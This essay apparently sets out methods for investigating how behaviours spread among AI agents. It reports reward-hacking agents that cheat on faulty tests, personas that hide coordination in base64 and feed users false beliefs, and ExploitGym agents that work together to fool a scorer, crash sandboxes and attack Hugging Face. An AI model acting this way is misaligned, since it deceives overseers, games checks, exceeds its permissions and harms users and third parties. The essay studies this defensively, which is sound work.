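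If selection had made these themes common, they should be much more frequent in the last column than in the one before it. Most are about as frequent, and convergence is much less frequent. Consciousness and persistence were already in 96% of new messages, so selection could hardly have made them more common. But they appeared in only 53% after the rewording, so the original request had evidently suggested them. Five other models also produced such messages. Four of them used many of the same themes, but Llama 3.3 mostly did not.

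The themes may still help a message spread, so the researchers tested messages that an LLM had rewritten without them. Any rewrite might weaken a message that many rounds of selection had improved, so in the coding team they also tested rewrites built around two of the themes. Both kinds of rewrite usually spread less well than the originals, but removing the themes reduced spread more, especially for messages with misaligned goals.

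Results in the virus chain were more mixed. Ideological messages usually did worse without the themes, but the one about American dominance did better. The action messages showed little overall difference, although one spread far less on Gemini 3 Flash and another spread better on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also evolved new messages while telling the LLM to avoid the themes, and some spread well. The themes seem to help on average, particularly with harmful ideologies, but a message can spread well without them.

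An investigator therefore needs both tests. Removing a theme shows whether it helps a message spread, and comparing the message with newly written ones shows whether selection made the theme common. Someone who ran only the removal test would have wrongly credited selection for themes that Kimi's messages had included from the start.

The comparison also matters when tracing which text came from which. Two agents that both write about resonance may never have been in contact, because many models produce this language when asked for a message that spreads. An odd file name or a wrong figure in both texts is better evidence that one came from the other, as the garbled names were in the chain letters.

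### Who wrote the variations

In textbook natural selection, variation arises without regard to what will succeed, but Kimi K2.5 wrote new messages to achieve a given goal. For the virus chain, the researchers gave it each promising message with its score and the full record of its most successful run, and told it to look for weaknesses and write a better version. They kept the best three messages in each generation, and Kimi wrote three new versions of each, usually for up to 14 generations.

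This combines a designer that predicts what will persuade an agent with a selection process that discards the designer's failed attempts. The action message that deletes files depended even more on design. The usual procedure had failed to produce a version that spread on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the coding agent Claude Code then succeeded by testing one version at a time, reading the results and revising the message.

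The researchers also chose how to score success, and for ideological messages the score rewarded keeping the ideology as well as spreading. Instructions to copy the text exactly would have helped with both, so their appearance doesn't show that selection for spread alone would have preserved the ideology.

A further experiment with a harmless payload, such as the whale catalogue, could separate the effects of design and selection. In one set of runs, an LLM would still try to improve the messages, but the experimenters would choose at random which ones to keep. Any improvement would then come from design. In another set, the experimenters would keep the messages that spread best, but the LLM would only paraphrase them, without knowing their scores or purpose. If those messages improved more than paraphrases kept at random, the difference would come from selection.

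## Rule out other causes of spread

Suppose twenty agents in a company's network start cataloguing whale calls in the same week. One of them may have recruited the others, or a message may have passed between them. But one person may also be running all twenty, or the agents may all have read the same instruction file. They may also have copied work they saw in a shared folder, or picked up an interest in whales from messages that never mention whales. In the last four cases, the project can become common without an agent recruiting others or a message with instructions to pass it on.

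### People running bots

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents are meant to post. It opened in late January 2026 and became famous within days, when agents seemed to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched it for messages that had spread from agent to agent. They began with about 1.4 million posts from the site's first seven weeks and removed one spam campaign for a cryptocurrency token, which left 0.7 million. They then used keywords to find posts such as requests to repost something or to change an agent's instructions, which left about 35,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that about 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, were attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

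To see whether any attempt had worked, the researchers looked for other posts with the same links or odd names, the same run of ten words, or a similar meaning. They found several groups of posts that looked like successful spread, but in nearly every group, one or a few agents had written almost all the posts.

The clearest case was an invitation to post in a community called m/askmoltys, which also asked agents to attach the invitation to their later posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync, probably all run by one person, wrote most of the messages. Some other agents did what the invitation asked, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did, and there was no sign that any agent had picked up the idea from another recruited agent. Although the invitation urged agents to spread it, the seven accounts did nearly all the spreading. It is easy to fill Moltbook with an idea this way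 because any post there can reach any agent.

The sudden end is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because agents on Moltbook rarely stayed long. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) followed the site for 40 days and found that 93% of the agents that posted or commented at least five times had gone silent before the last two days. An investigator should therefore compare the decline of a suspected message with activity on the rest of the site. The keyword search was also limited, because it could find only messages that contained an open request.

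The one partial exception was Crustafarianism, a tongue-in-cheek religion about crustaceans and moulting. One agent wrote most of these posts too, but others kept posting briefly after that agent slowed down. The religion came with software that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with its teachings. Fewer than ten posts with installation instructions came from agents other than the main poster, so converts rarely advertised the software themselves.

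Crustafarianism was also popular with people online, and Papadopoulos and colleagues note that some owners may have taken an interest and involved their agents. In that case, the idea could still be a transmissible variant, but its hosts would be people. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an early study of Moltbook, leaves open whether the religious language came from the agents' prompts, coordination among the agents, or both.

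### What posting times reveal

Owners can shape what an agent posts by editing its files, telling it what to write, or posting through its account with a script. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect this from post times. Agents on Moltbook wake at set intervals to check the site, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person may prompt it at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.4.

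Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including Crustafarianism and claims of consciousness, to the first account that posted about each. None of those accounts posted at clearly regular intervals, and the first to post about Crustafarianism did so irregularly.

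The main test of the method came when a security failure took Moltbook offline, for 44 hours by Li's count, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that agents run by people came back first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents coming back first. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown is poor support for the method.

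The regularity of an agent's posting is also an unreliable sign of whether it acts autonomously. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted both comments and posts, and found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study. Yet these agents acted in bursts too fast for a person to type, so a script can produce irregular timing. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions. A person's bots can also post at regular intervals. The seven m/askmoltys accounts posted so evenly that Li's measure would probably class them as autonomous.

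Other estimates of human control are much lower. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) looked for signs such as few posts at night or long daily silences, and flagged 8.8% of a sample of agents as possibly controlled by people. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates the share at 15–20% of active posters, based on posting patterns and what profiles disclosed. The samples and definitions differ, but the estimates are too far apart to justify deciding who is behind an account from its own posting rhythm alone.

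Timing across accounts is more revealing. Li found four accounts that wrote nearly a third of the comments collected in the first part of the study, almost all on one day. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, so a search for repeated text could easily have missed them.

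A company investigating its own network should be able to tell from its records whether a person, a schedule or a message from another agent started each run, so it doesn't have to guess from timestamps.

### Imitation

An agent may also copy what another agent does without being asked. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and analysis in advance.

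Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected, which its instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a file with their teammates' submissions from the previous round, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each one.

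Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap could exist because certain problems tempt every agent to cheat. Vaid also ran experiments that gave agents the same problems but showed them different examples in planted files. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% on GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

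Cheating could also spread between agents. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, no agent copied the cheater.

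Nobody in these networks asked anyone to cheat. In a separate experiment, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended its method in a team chat, compared with 54 of 84 without the recommendation. Messages could still affect behavior, since a warning from an honest teammate cut the number to 18.

Agents copy the cheat because it helps with their own task, so it is a transmissible variant only in the loose sense that it spreads by being copied. An operator can take away the reason for copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Repairing the faulty test should remove the reason altogether.

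The habit of cheating also survived poorly in notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A message that hosts save in SOUL.md is much more likely to survive such a handover.

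To check for imitation, an investigator can test the effects of the catalogue and the messages separately. Some new agents would find the half-finished whale catalogue in a shared folder but receive no messages about it, others would receive only the messages, and a third group would get both. If as many agents join after seeing the catalogue alone as after getting both, the messages aren't needed to explain the spread. A recruiter might have left the catalogue there as bait, though, so the investigator should still find out who put it there and what they stood to gain.

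### Hidden influence

Agents can pass on some traits through messages that don't mention those traits. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses odd links that models form between numbers and unrelated ideas. For example, telling the small model Qwen2.5-7B to love the number 613 makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

The researchers put six agents in a chain, each writing to the next. They told the first to love a certain number and make sure everyone mentioned it. Afterwards they asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent had named the target animal.

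Talking about any number can shift the answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random numbers. On average, numbers linked to lions made the first agent name the lion 20 times as often as random numbers did. The second agent named it about six times as often and the last about twice as often. In the first three agents, the effect was statistically clear for nearly all of the ten animals tested, but in the last agent it was clear for only three. A second experiment compared numbers that make the model slightly more truthful with numbers that make it slightly less truthful. The average difference in accuracy was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third.

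The first agent promoted the number openly, and the number carried the preference for lions, which no reader would notice. An investigator who finds the same unexplained trait in several agents should therefore look for something else that they all keep repeating.

One check is to replace incidental details in the messages, such as numbers and names, while keeping the meaning and the model the same. If the trait disappears, the details were probably carrying it. A less reliable check is to show the messages to an agent that runs on another model. The links between details and traits differ between models, so a hidden influence should mostly disappear, while an open argument may still persuade the agent. But models also differ in how easily they are persuaded. Weckbecker and colleagues tested only two small models, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in the much larger ones that companies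 now use.

### A common cause

Agents can also arrive at the same idea without influencing each other. Copies of one model share its habits, and different models share some too, as shown by the talk of resonance and consciousness in newly written messages. A shared task or shared instructions may also lead agents to the same idea.

In the first round, for example, Vaid's team agents cheated more than agents working alone because their instructions contained an extra sentence, which said that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. In that round, 33% of team agents cheated, compared with 7% of lone agents, although the shared file was still empty and no agent had seen another's work. Lone agents that received the extra sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

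Moltbook gave all its agents the same instruction files. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of the content Li collected used the phrase "my human" or similar language about an agent's owner. The phrase was in the site's own suggestions for what to post, so agents could have picked it up there rather than from each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 41 saved versions of the files and found that every example of how to post used the community m/general. That community held 63% of all posts, partly because of the examples and partly because cryptocurrency spammers used it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that direct interaction on Moltbook did not make agents more alike, which is another reason not to treat similarity there as evidence of contact.

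Changing agents' instructions can show how much those instructions affect their behavior. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to the new wording, but they had only a few days of data after the change, and the site had rewritten much of the instruction file at the same time. Giving the new wording to a random half of the agents would have been a stronger test.

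A change to a shared file can even look like gradual spread. From early February, Moltbook agents fetched their instructions about every 30 minutes, each on its own schedule, so a new line in the file would have reached them one after another. But the order in which they changed would depend on when they fetched the file, not on which agents they had talked to.

The most direct check is to run isolated control agents, with the same model, instructions and task but no contact with the others. Suppose 18 of 40 connected agents take up the whale project. If 16 of 40 isolated agents also do, contact explains little or none of the uptake, but if only 2 do, it explains most of it. The match has to be exact, because a single sentence was enough to mislead in the cheating experiments. Repeating the comparison in several separate networks also helps, as it does with message chains.

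### A procedure for telling them apart

The first two steps need only logs, so an investigator can begin with them while the network is still running.

1. Timing. For each agent, note when it first showed the behaviour and when it first had contact with an agent that already did. If many changed before any contact, compare the dates with updates to their model, instructions and tasks. If several accounts act in step, find out who runs them.

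2. Second hops. Look for agents that got the idea from a convert and had no access to the original source. If there are none, a person's bots or a shared file may explain everything. If there are many, neither is a full explanation, but imitation and hidden influence remain possible, because both can pass through several agents.

3. Removal of the source. Stop the suspected accounts, or take away the shared sentence or the example, and watch agents that join afterwards. Older agents may carry on from their own notes. If new agents keep taking up the idea from converts, it no longer needs its source. If they don't, the source was sustaining it, though a self-spreading message with R below 1 would also die out.

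4. Isolated control agents. Divide new agents into four sets and compare how often each takes up the idea. The table shows which sets should do so if only one explanation is true.

| What the new agents receive | Common cause | Imitation | Hidden influence | Open appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the network | Yes | No | No | No |
| The others' work, without messages | Yes | Yes | Only if the work contains the same details | No |
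| Messages with incidental details replaced | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The original messages | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Several causes may operate at once, so the differences in rates matter more than a yes-or-no answer. An open appeal may also come from a person's bots, so the investigator needs the first three steps too. If the appeal persuades new agents and they pass it on after the source has gone, the next step is to test whether they do so because they expect the agents they recruit to help.

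## Apply the tests to personas that ask users to post them

Spiral Personas are chatbot characters that encourage users to post texts that recreate the characters. Because these personas depend on people to spread, an investigator has to consider the user's motives as well as the persona's. Selection may still determine which texts become common.

### What Adele Lopez found

Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She did this by hand so that no AI could sabotage the research. She found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next months and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most seemed to begin with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model offered in ChatGPT, though users could move a persona to other companies' models.

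In a typical case, a user reports in April that their chatbot has "awakened". In May the user introduces it on Reddit, and the two begin to write posts together. By June the pair, which users call a dyad, has a project. In July the AI writes nearly everything, including long exchanges with other personas that the users copy back and forth. In August many users return to their old interests. Lopez notes that the timing and order vary, and that she arranged some stages by month to tell the story.

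Many of the projects produce more personas. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a Spiral Persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore is a fuller description of one persona, which lets its user revive it in a new chat or on another model. Other pairs founded forums, wrote manifestos or campaigned for AI rights. Lopez's *Parasitic AI* (2026), written for the non-profit CivAI, reports that about 30% of cases led to a project. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism* (2026) gives her rough estimate of about 10,000 total cases at one point in 2025.

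Lopez could find only people who posted. Her sample would therefore miss most personas that never asked their users to share anything, and most users who refused. The share of all such personas that start projects could be far below 30%. She also had few transcripts of the private chats, so she usually couldn't see whether the persona or the user had first suggested posting.

### Emergent and agentic parasites

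Lopez calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user in a way that helps such personas multiply, for instance by feeding false beliefs. Parasites in nature need no intentions, and she distinguishes two possibilities for AI. An emergent parasite has arrived by chance at a set of ideas that perpetuates itself, often with a user who wants to bring out strange behaviour and show it off. An agentic parasite spreads deliberately. The first is roughly a transmissible variant and the second a strategic recruiter. Lopez thinks the behaviour is mostly emergent, though she doesn't treat the possibilities as mutually exclusive.

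Her main evidence for agency is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things. Some users were upset to find that others had apparently stolen their insights, which suggests that the themes often arose independently. But a shared model would also explain this. TechRepublic reports that Lopez later induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Its training data ended in August 2024, before the Spiral posts took off, so it can't have learned the behaviour from them. Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise traced most of the recurring themes in their messages to the model that wrote them. The shared themes are evidence of what models tend to talk about, but they don't establish whether a persona expects new recruits to help it.

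### Whom the personas reached

The strongest predictors of taking up the persona that Lopez noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To her surprise, romantic or sexual role-play with AI did not seem to be a factor. GPT-4o responded to anyone who opened it, so these traits don't show whether it approached some users more than others. To find out, an investigator would need chats from similar people who never posted. Even then, a preference for receptive users would be weaker evidence of strategy than a preference for useful ones, such as programmers who could run the persona on another system.

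The choice of where to post is mixed evidence of strategy. Users put their personas' texts on many forums, including ordinary ones whose moderators soon removed them. The removals did little to deter the users, which is evidence against a careful recruiter choosing the forums. But the removals often led users to found their own forums, which is a sensible response, though the user, not the persona, may have thought of it.

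Many of the accounts drew little or no engagement, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. That would be a poor result for someone trying to convert readers, but it hardly matters for some of the manifestos, which openly aim to influence the training data of future models. A persona with this aim should prefer sites where developers collect text and lose interest in sites that block that collection.

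One conversation looks much more like planned recruitment. Two personas exchanged a description of base64, a standard way of encoding text, and then used it for the rest of the conversation, so their users probably couldn't follow. Lopez decoded the conversation, and CivAI reports that one message set quotas for posts on X, Reddit and Medium and listed jobs for recruits. A recruit's first task was to try a seed on several AI systems and report back.

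A strategic recruiter would give recruits useful work. But LLMs can write organisation charts as fiction, and Lopez found other personas' plans for replacing civilisation silly and unrealistic. The evidence of strategy would be much stronger if the personas had kept to the quotas, matched jobs to users' skills and changed their seeds after reading the reports.

### What happened when GPT-4o went away

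OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it within days after users campaigned for it, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. According to CivAI's March 2026 article, about half of the tracked accounts had stopped posting about the Spiral since the first withdrawal. TechRepublic, citing The Verge, reported that posts fell sharply after the February retirement, but Lopez said about half of her original accounts were still active. CivAI published its figure after both withdrawals, so the figure doesn't show how many accounts stopped posting because of each one.

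The commenter on *Persona Parasitology* who suspected training for engagement took the decline as evidence that GPT-4o's training was responsible. The commenter wrote that new cases stopped forming at scale once the model was gone, and that the seeds and secret codes were mostly decoration.

It is uncertain which change to GPT-4o caused the rise that began at the start of April 2025. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the alignment problem is upstream of the model* attributes it to OpenAI's decision to release an excessively flattering version that month. Lopez dates that release to 28 April, which is too late to explain the rise, and suspects an update of 27 March instead. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI announced it on 10 April, after the rise had begun.

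The training explanation and the self-spreading explanation can both be partly right. Suppose GPT-4o produces new personas spontaneously at a steady rate, and each one leads to R others on average through seeds. If R is below 1, the number of cases levels off, and R then equals the proportion of cases that began with another persona's seed. If that proportion were 30%, each case would lead to 0.3 others, and the number of cases would shrink once the spontaneous ones stopped.

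Lopez's evidence about this proportion is mixed. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often started with a seed, but she later wrote that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. Checking when a seed first appeared in each chat would give better evidence than counting posts.

The withdrawals removed the model that wrote the texts but left the value of recruits unclear, so they weren't devaluation tests either. A better test would start many chats from the same seed and tell some personas that their descriptions are safe in an archive and will be run again. It would tell the personas in control chats that an unrelated file is safe. A persona that asks users to post it in order to survive should ask less often after hearing that its own description is safe than after the control message. Lopez expects that agentic parasites would give up parasitism if they had better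 options, such as computing time of their own. She has also set up an archive for personas, so experimenters wouldn't have to lie about it.

### Campaigns by people who wanted the model back

An OpenAI employee known as roon received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return that GPT-4o had clearly written. Lopez first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to inspire such a campaign, but she was less sure by the time of CivAI's article. We would expect a strategic recruiter to ask for more help when it faces removal.

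But the users had their own reasons. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some were building their own versions days before the model's retirement. Eight months after the retirement, the campaign was still running, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). In October 2026 one supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights. He admired how well it followed his jokes and tone in a live video conversation, which has nothing to do with the Spiral. Someone who is fond of a model may also ask it to draft the letter. Evidence of recruitment would have to come from chats in which GPT-4o learned of its retirement and asked for help before the user offered any.

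A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* took this objection further, arguing that people who believe a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it. Describing them only as hosts, the commenter said, would be like describing Christians without mentioning their beliefs. Lopez replied that parasitism doesn't depend on the host's consent, and gave the example of an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus, which might feel happy and want to share the feeling. She also thought the personas had encouraged an inflated sense of importance in their users, though another commenter thought they had more likely reinforced one that was already there.

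Another reply was that personas will claim to be conscious whether or not they are, because the claim helps them spread. The first commenter answered that this is a theory about what people believe and how they act on it. That seems right, because selection can't explain why claims of suffering are common unless they make users more likely to pass a persona on. An experimenter can check this by giving new users versions of a persona with and without such claims.

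### How much a seed carries

Selection requires inheritance, and it isn't clear how much a new persona inherits from the seed that produced it. A commenter compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits little information, because the other protein could already take that shape. Likewise, a seed may only trigger something already present in the model. Selection could then favor seeds that trigger it more reliably, but it would do little to shape the persona's character.

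Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the expected kind. That doesn't show whether each new persona resembled the one that wrote its seed. Another commenter, who described losing touch with reality for months while using chatbots, reported that a short text recreated the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though reasoning models tended to drift away from it. The commenter was the only judge of the likeness and had no comparison. A proper test would give several seeds to new chats and ask people who hadn't seen the seeds to match each new persona to the one that wrote its seed.

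Some messages convey very little information. Lopez asked several models to translate a text made of emoji and other symbols. ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3.5 all found something about connection and escaping restrictions. Kimi K2 read much of it as practical advice on handling ideas and notes. Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning in it, though Lopez thought one of its answers showed that it was lying. When models read a message this differently, a general mood might survive several hops, but an exact plan would not.

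It is also unclear whether requests to share became more common. Lopez reports that pairs deliberately designed and tested seeds, so the variation was not blind. Measuring selection would require dated copies of every seed, including those that failed, but a public forum mostly preserves those someone thought worth posting.

### Sincere personas in a spreading pattern

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas says that selection acts on a pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom of that pattern. A person under the persona's influence is a host for the pattern, and he thinks the AI is too. The persona's intentions can therefore differ completely from the pattern's effects.

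For example, a persona may sincerely dread the end of a chat. Users who feel sorry for it may post its description, and patterns that produce such dread will then become more common than patterns that produce contentment, even if nobody is lying. If developers learn to detect and remove deceptive personas, the sincere ones that still spread will have less competition.

A persona's account of its own motives is therefore poor evidence. When one user confronted ChatGPT after six months, it confessed that it had been trying to please. CivAI's article treats the confession as probably another attempt to please. Even sincerity doesn't rule out strategy, since a persona that honestly wants company may ask its user to post a seed because it expects the seed to bring some.

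Douglas also expects the harm a pattern does to depend on how it spreads. A pattern that depends on a long relationship does best if its user stays well enough to keep talking. One that spreads through public posts can do more damage, as long as the user can still post. Once a manifesto reaches training data, it can spread without its user. If AIs pass the pattern directly to one another, harming people no longer makes it less likely to spread, though harm won't necessarily help it spread either.

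### Checking the forecasts in late 2026

Douglas expected Spiral Personas to split into strains within about a year and to specialise by audience, site and way of spreading. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, he would count that as evidence against strong selection. He would also count it against his approach if single personas kept spreading by many routes at once.

The candidates for new strains are weak. *Spiralware*, by Pollak, describes commercial products that exploit the same sense of personal significance. One example is The Architect, an AI that the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant announced to more than 700,000 Instagram followers in early 2025. Grant already had an audience, and his announcement came before Douglas made his forecast. Crustafarianism, the religion on Moltbook, has different imagery, but NPR (2026) explains that people can give their bots personalities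 before the bots join the site. In August 2026, TechRepublic was still describing similar language and themes across unrelated accounts and models.

Douglas acknowledged that strains might take longer to appear if few people were affected. A generation of one or two weeks gives 26 to 52 generations in a year. In the earlier example, a version with a 25% advantage went from 1% of copies to half in 21 rounds. A year would therefore have been long enough for a strain with a large advantage to take over if most personas came from seeds. If most arose spontaneously, selection would have had much less effect.

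Douglas next forecast that features which help transmission would last, including a desire for continuity, advocacy of AI rights and the spreading of seeds. He expected spirals and alchemical symbols to be less stable. The features he expected to last are still there, but so are the spirals, which he did say might help transmission. Investigators who look for Spiralism by name could also easily miss a strain that had dropped the spiral. They should search for requests to post and pleas for continuity, and leave the familiar imagery out of their search terms.

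Douglas also expected personas to adapt within months if developers began to suppress them. Lopez had documented coded conversations before Douglas wrote, so they don't test this prediction, but they do suggest how personas might adapt. The two personas that switched to base64 did so within one conversation, too quickly for selection among many failed disguises. They either reasoned their way to it or imitated stories about secret messages. To attribute adaptation to selection, an investigator would need to find a variety of disguises, most of which moderators caught, and a few survivors that others copied.

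His least confident forecast was that cases would divide into mild and severe ones, with fewer in between. Public posts can't test it, because mild cases attract no attention. Severe cases don't necessarily support it either, because selection doesn't favour harm unless it helps a pattern spread. Brinsa recounts reports of dangerous delusions involving Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, but in each account the chatbot drew in one person and made no copies of itself.

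### Strategic or selected may be a matter of degree

Spiral Personas fit the middle ground between careful design and blind selection that Douglas described under his essay. Pairs write and test seeds on purpose, but they probably foresee only part of what makes a seed succeed, and other people decide which ones to copy. A successful seed may therefore result from both strategy and selection, and an investigator can ask how much each contributed.

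Suppose that seeds from the start of a year bring out a persona in 20% of new chats, and seeds from the end of the year do so in 50%. An investigator who has every version and knows which came from which could test them all on the same model, then use the Price equation to separate selection from editing in each round of copying. To divide the edits further, the investigator could have personas rewrite the same seeds after learning that new copies would do nothing for them. With invented results, the 30-point gain might break down like this:

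| Source of the gain | Percentage points | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| People copied the better versions more often | 18 | 60% |
| Edits that stopped when copies no longer helped the persona | 8 | 27% |
| Edits that continued anyway | 4 | 13% |

Only the 8 points are evidence of strategy by the persona. The 4 points could come from the model's writing habits or its tendency to please the user. If users made some of the edits themselves, the investigator would have to count those separately.

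The shares show how the improvement came about, not what would happen if one source disappeared. Without edits, people would have had no better versions to copy, so preventing edits could have eliminated all 30 points of improvement instead of 12.

The mixture may also differ between stages. GPT-4o's training could explain why a persona appeared, the user's beliefs could explain why they posted its seed, and selection could explain why that seed became common. Private chats would help to separate these stages. Brinsa describes a Stanford study of delusional conversations in which people tended to introduce delusions in short bursts, while chatbots sustained them for longer. The largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. An investigator could analyse requests to post in the same way, by recording who first raised the idea, who returned to it and whether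 the persona dropped it after the user refused.

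## Apply the tests to the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Spiral Personas need people to post their texts, and most of the chats behind those posts are private. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote to each other directly, and OpenAI kept their messages and private reasoning. An investigator with those records can often see who asked for help, what they asked for and why another agent agreed.

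The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

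Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. They wrongly believed that the software scoring the test would check how they had got the flag and fail them for cheating. So they spent much of their joint effort learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to penalize them for it.

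### Whom the recruiters asked

Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, agents wanted to know what the scorer did after an agent submitted its work. An agent that volunteered to test this could arrange for a report to reach the board, but it might lose its score if it made a mistake, and it would shut down before it could use the result.

An agent called PHASEONE[big] organised much of this work. (The "[big]" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI removed.) It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a job that traced back to it. The recruiters it appointed were often long-running agents. For the risky experiments, they sought out agents that had nearly used up the computation they were allowed.

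These requests went selectively to agents near the end of their budgets, which makes sense for a strategic recruiter. Such an agent has less to lose, so it is more likely to agree. It will also produce a result sooner if the experiment begins when it submits its work. But it would be a poor host for a self-spreading message, because it would soon stop running and could no longer pass it on.

The agents also tailored their arguments to the target. One told a poisoned agent that it had no score left to lose and that its result could save hundreds of others. When an agent that had not seen its flag asked about an untested cheating technique, its developer advised the agent to wait, saying its clean record was worth more.

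The stronger evidence for this selection is that PHASEONE[big] told its recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. A list of the volunteers would not be enough to show it, since such agents may be common on the list partly because they put themselves forward. On 9 July, before PHASEONE[big] made the scorer experiments a priority, several agents near the end of their budgets had tried running them without a recruiter asking.

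The recruiters did not always follow this rule. Agents urged one called EARLY[big] to end its run for an experiment, although it had a very large budget left. It objected that it would lose its own chance of success, then agreed, reasoning that as a poisoned agent it probably had little chance anyway. The others may have thought the experiment was worth losing an agent with so much budget left, or they may have stopped weighing such losses. Wijk and colleagues found the case late and could not determine how it ended.

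### How requests changed with the cost

On 9 July, an agent reported that its sandbox had crashed and restarted. Other agents thought a restart might help them cheat, and one urged an agent with little budget left to cause a crash on purpose. That agent agreed, announced its attempt and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, agents began warning each other not to repeat the test. Afterwards they were much more cautious about forcing crashes, and PHASEONE[big] later assigned an agent to look for a method that did no damage.

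A strategic recruiter should change its requests in this way when it learns that an experiment destroys the volunteer and produces nothing. But the agents may also have stopped because they were following the warnings. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, a warning from a single teammate changed what many agents did. Experimenters could tell these explanations apart by telling some agents only that the volunteer had disappeared, and also showing others the warnings.

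The agent that first proposed the scorer experiments later prepared one of its own. Minutes before submitting its work, it reasoned that the experiment would add little to what was already on the board, while the risk to its own task might be over 20%, so it removed the experiment. An agent that was only repeating a popular idea would have had no reason to drop it then. However, this agent was deciding about a risk to itself, while the recruiters were asking others to take the risk.

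It is harder to say whether requests ended when a job was done, because the recruiters never got what they wanted. A volunteer recruited early on 11 July revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. Recruiting continued after that, but agents still didn't know whether the scorer would accept a cheat, and the discovery helped them design more precise experiments. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

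The end of the attack doesn't settle the matter either. PHASEONE[big] had asked agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. They found none, and PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest, as a strategic recruiter would. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Requests would have fallen after these events whether they were strategic recruitment or self-spreading messages.

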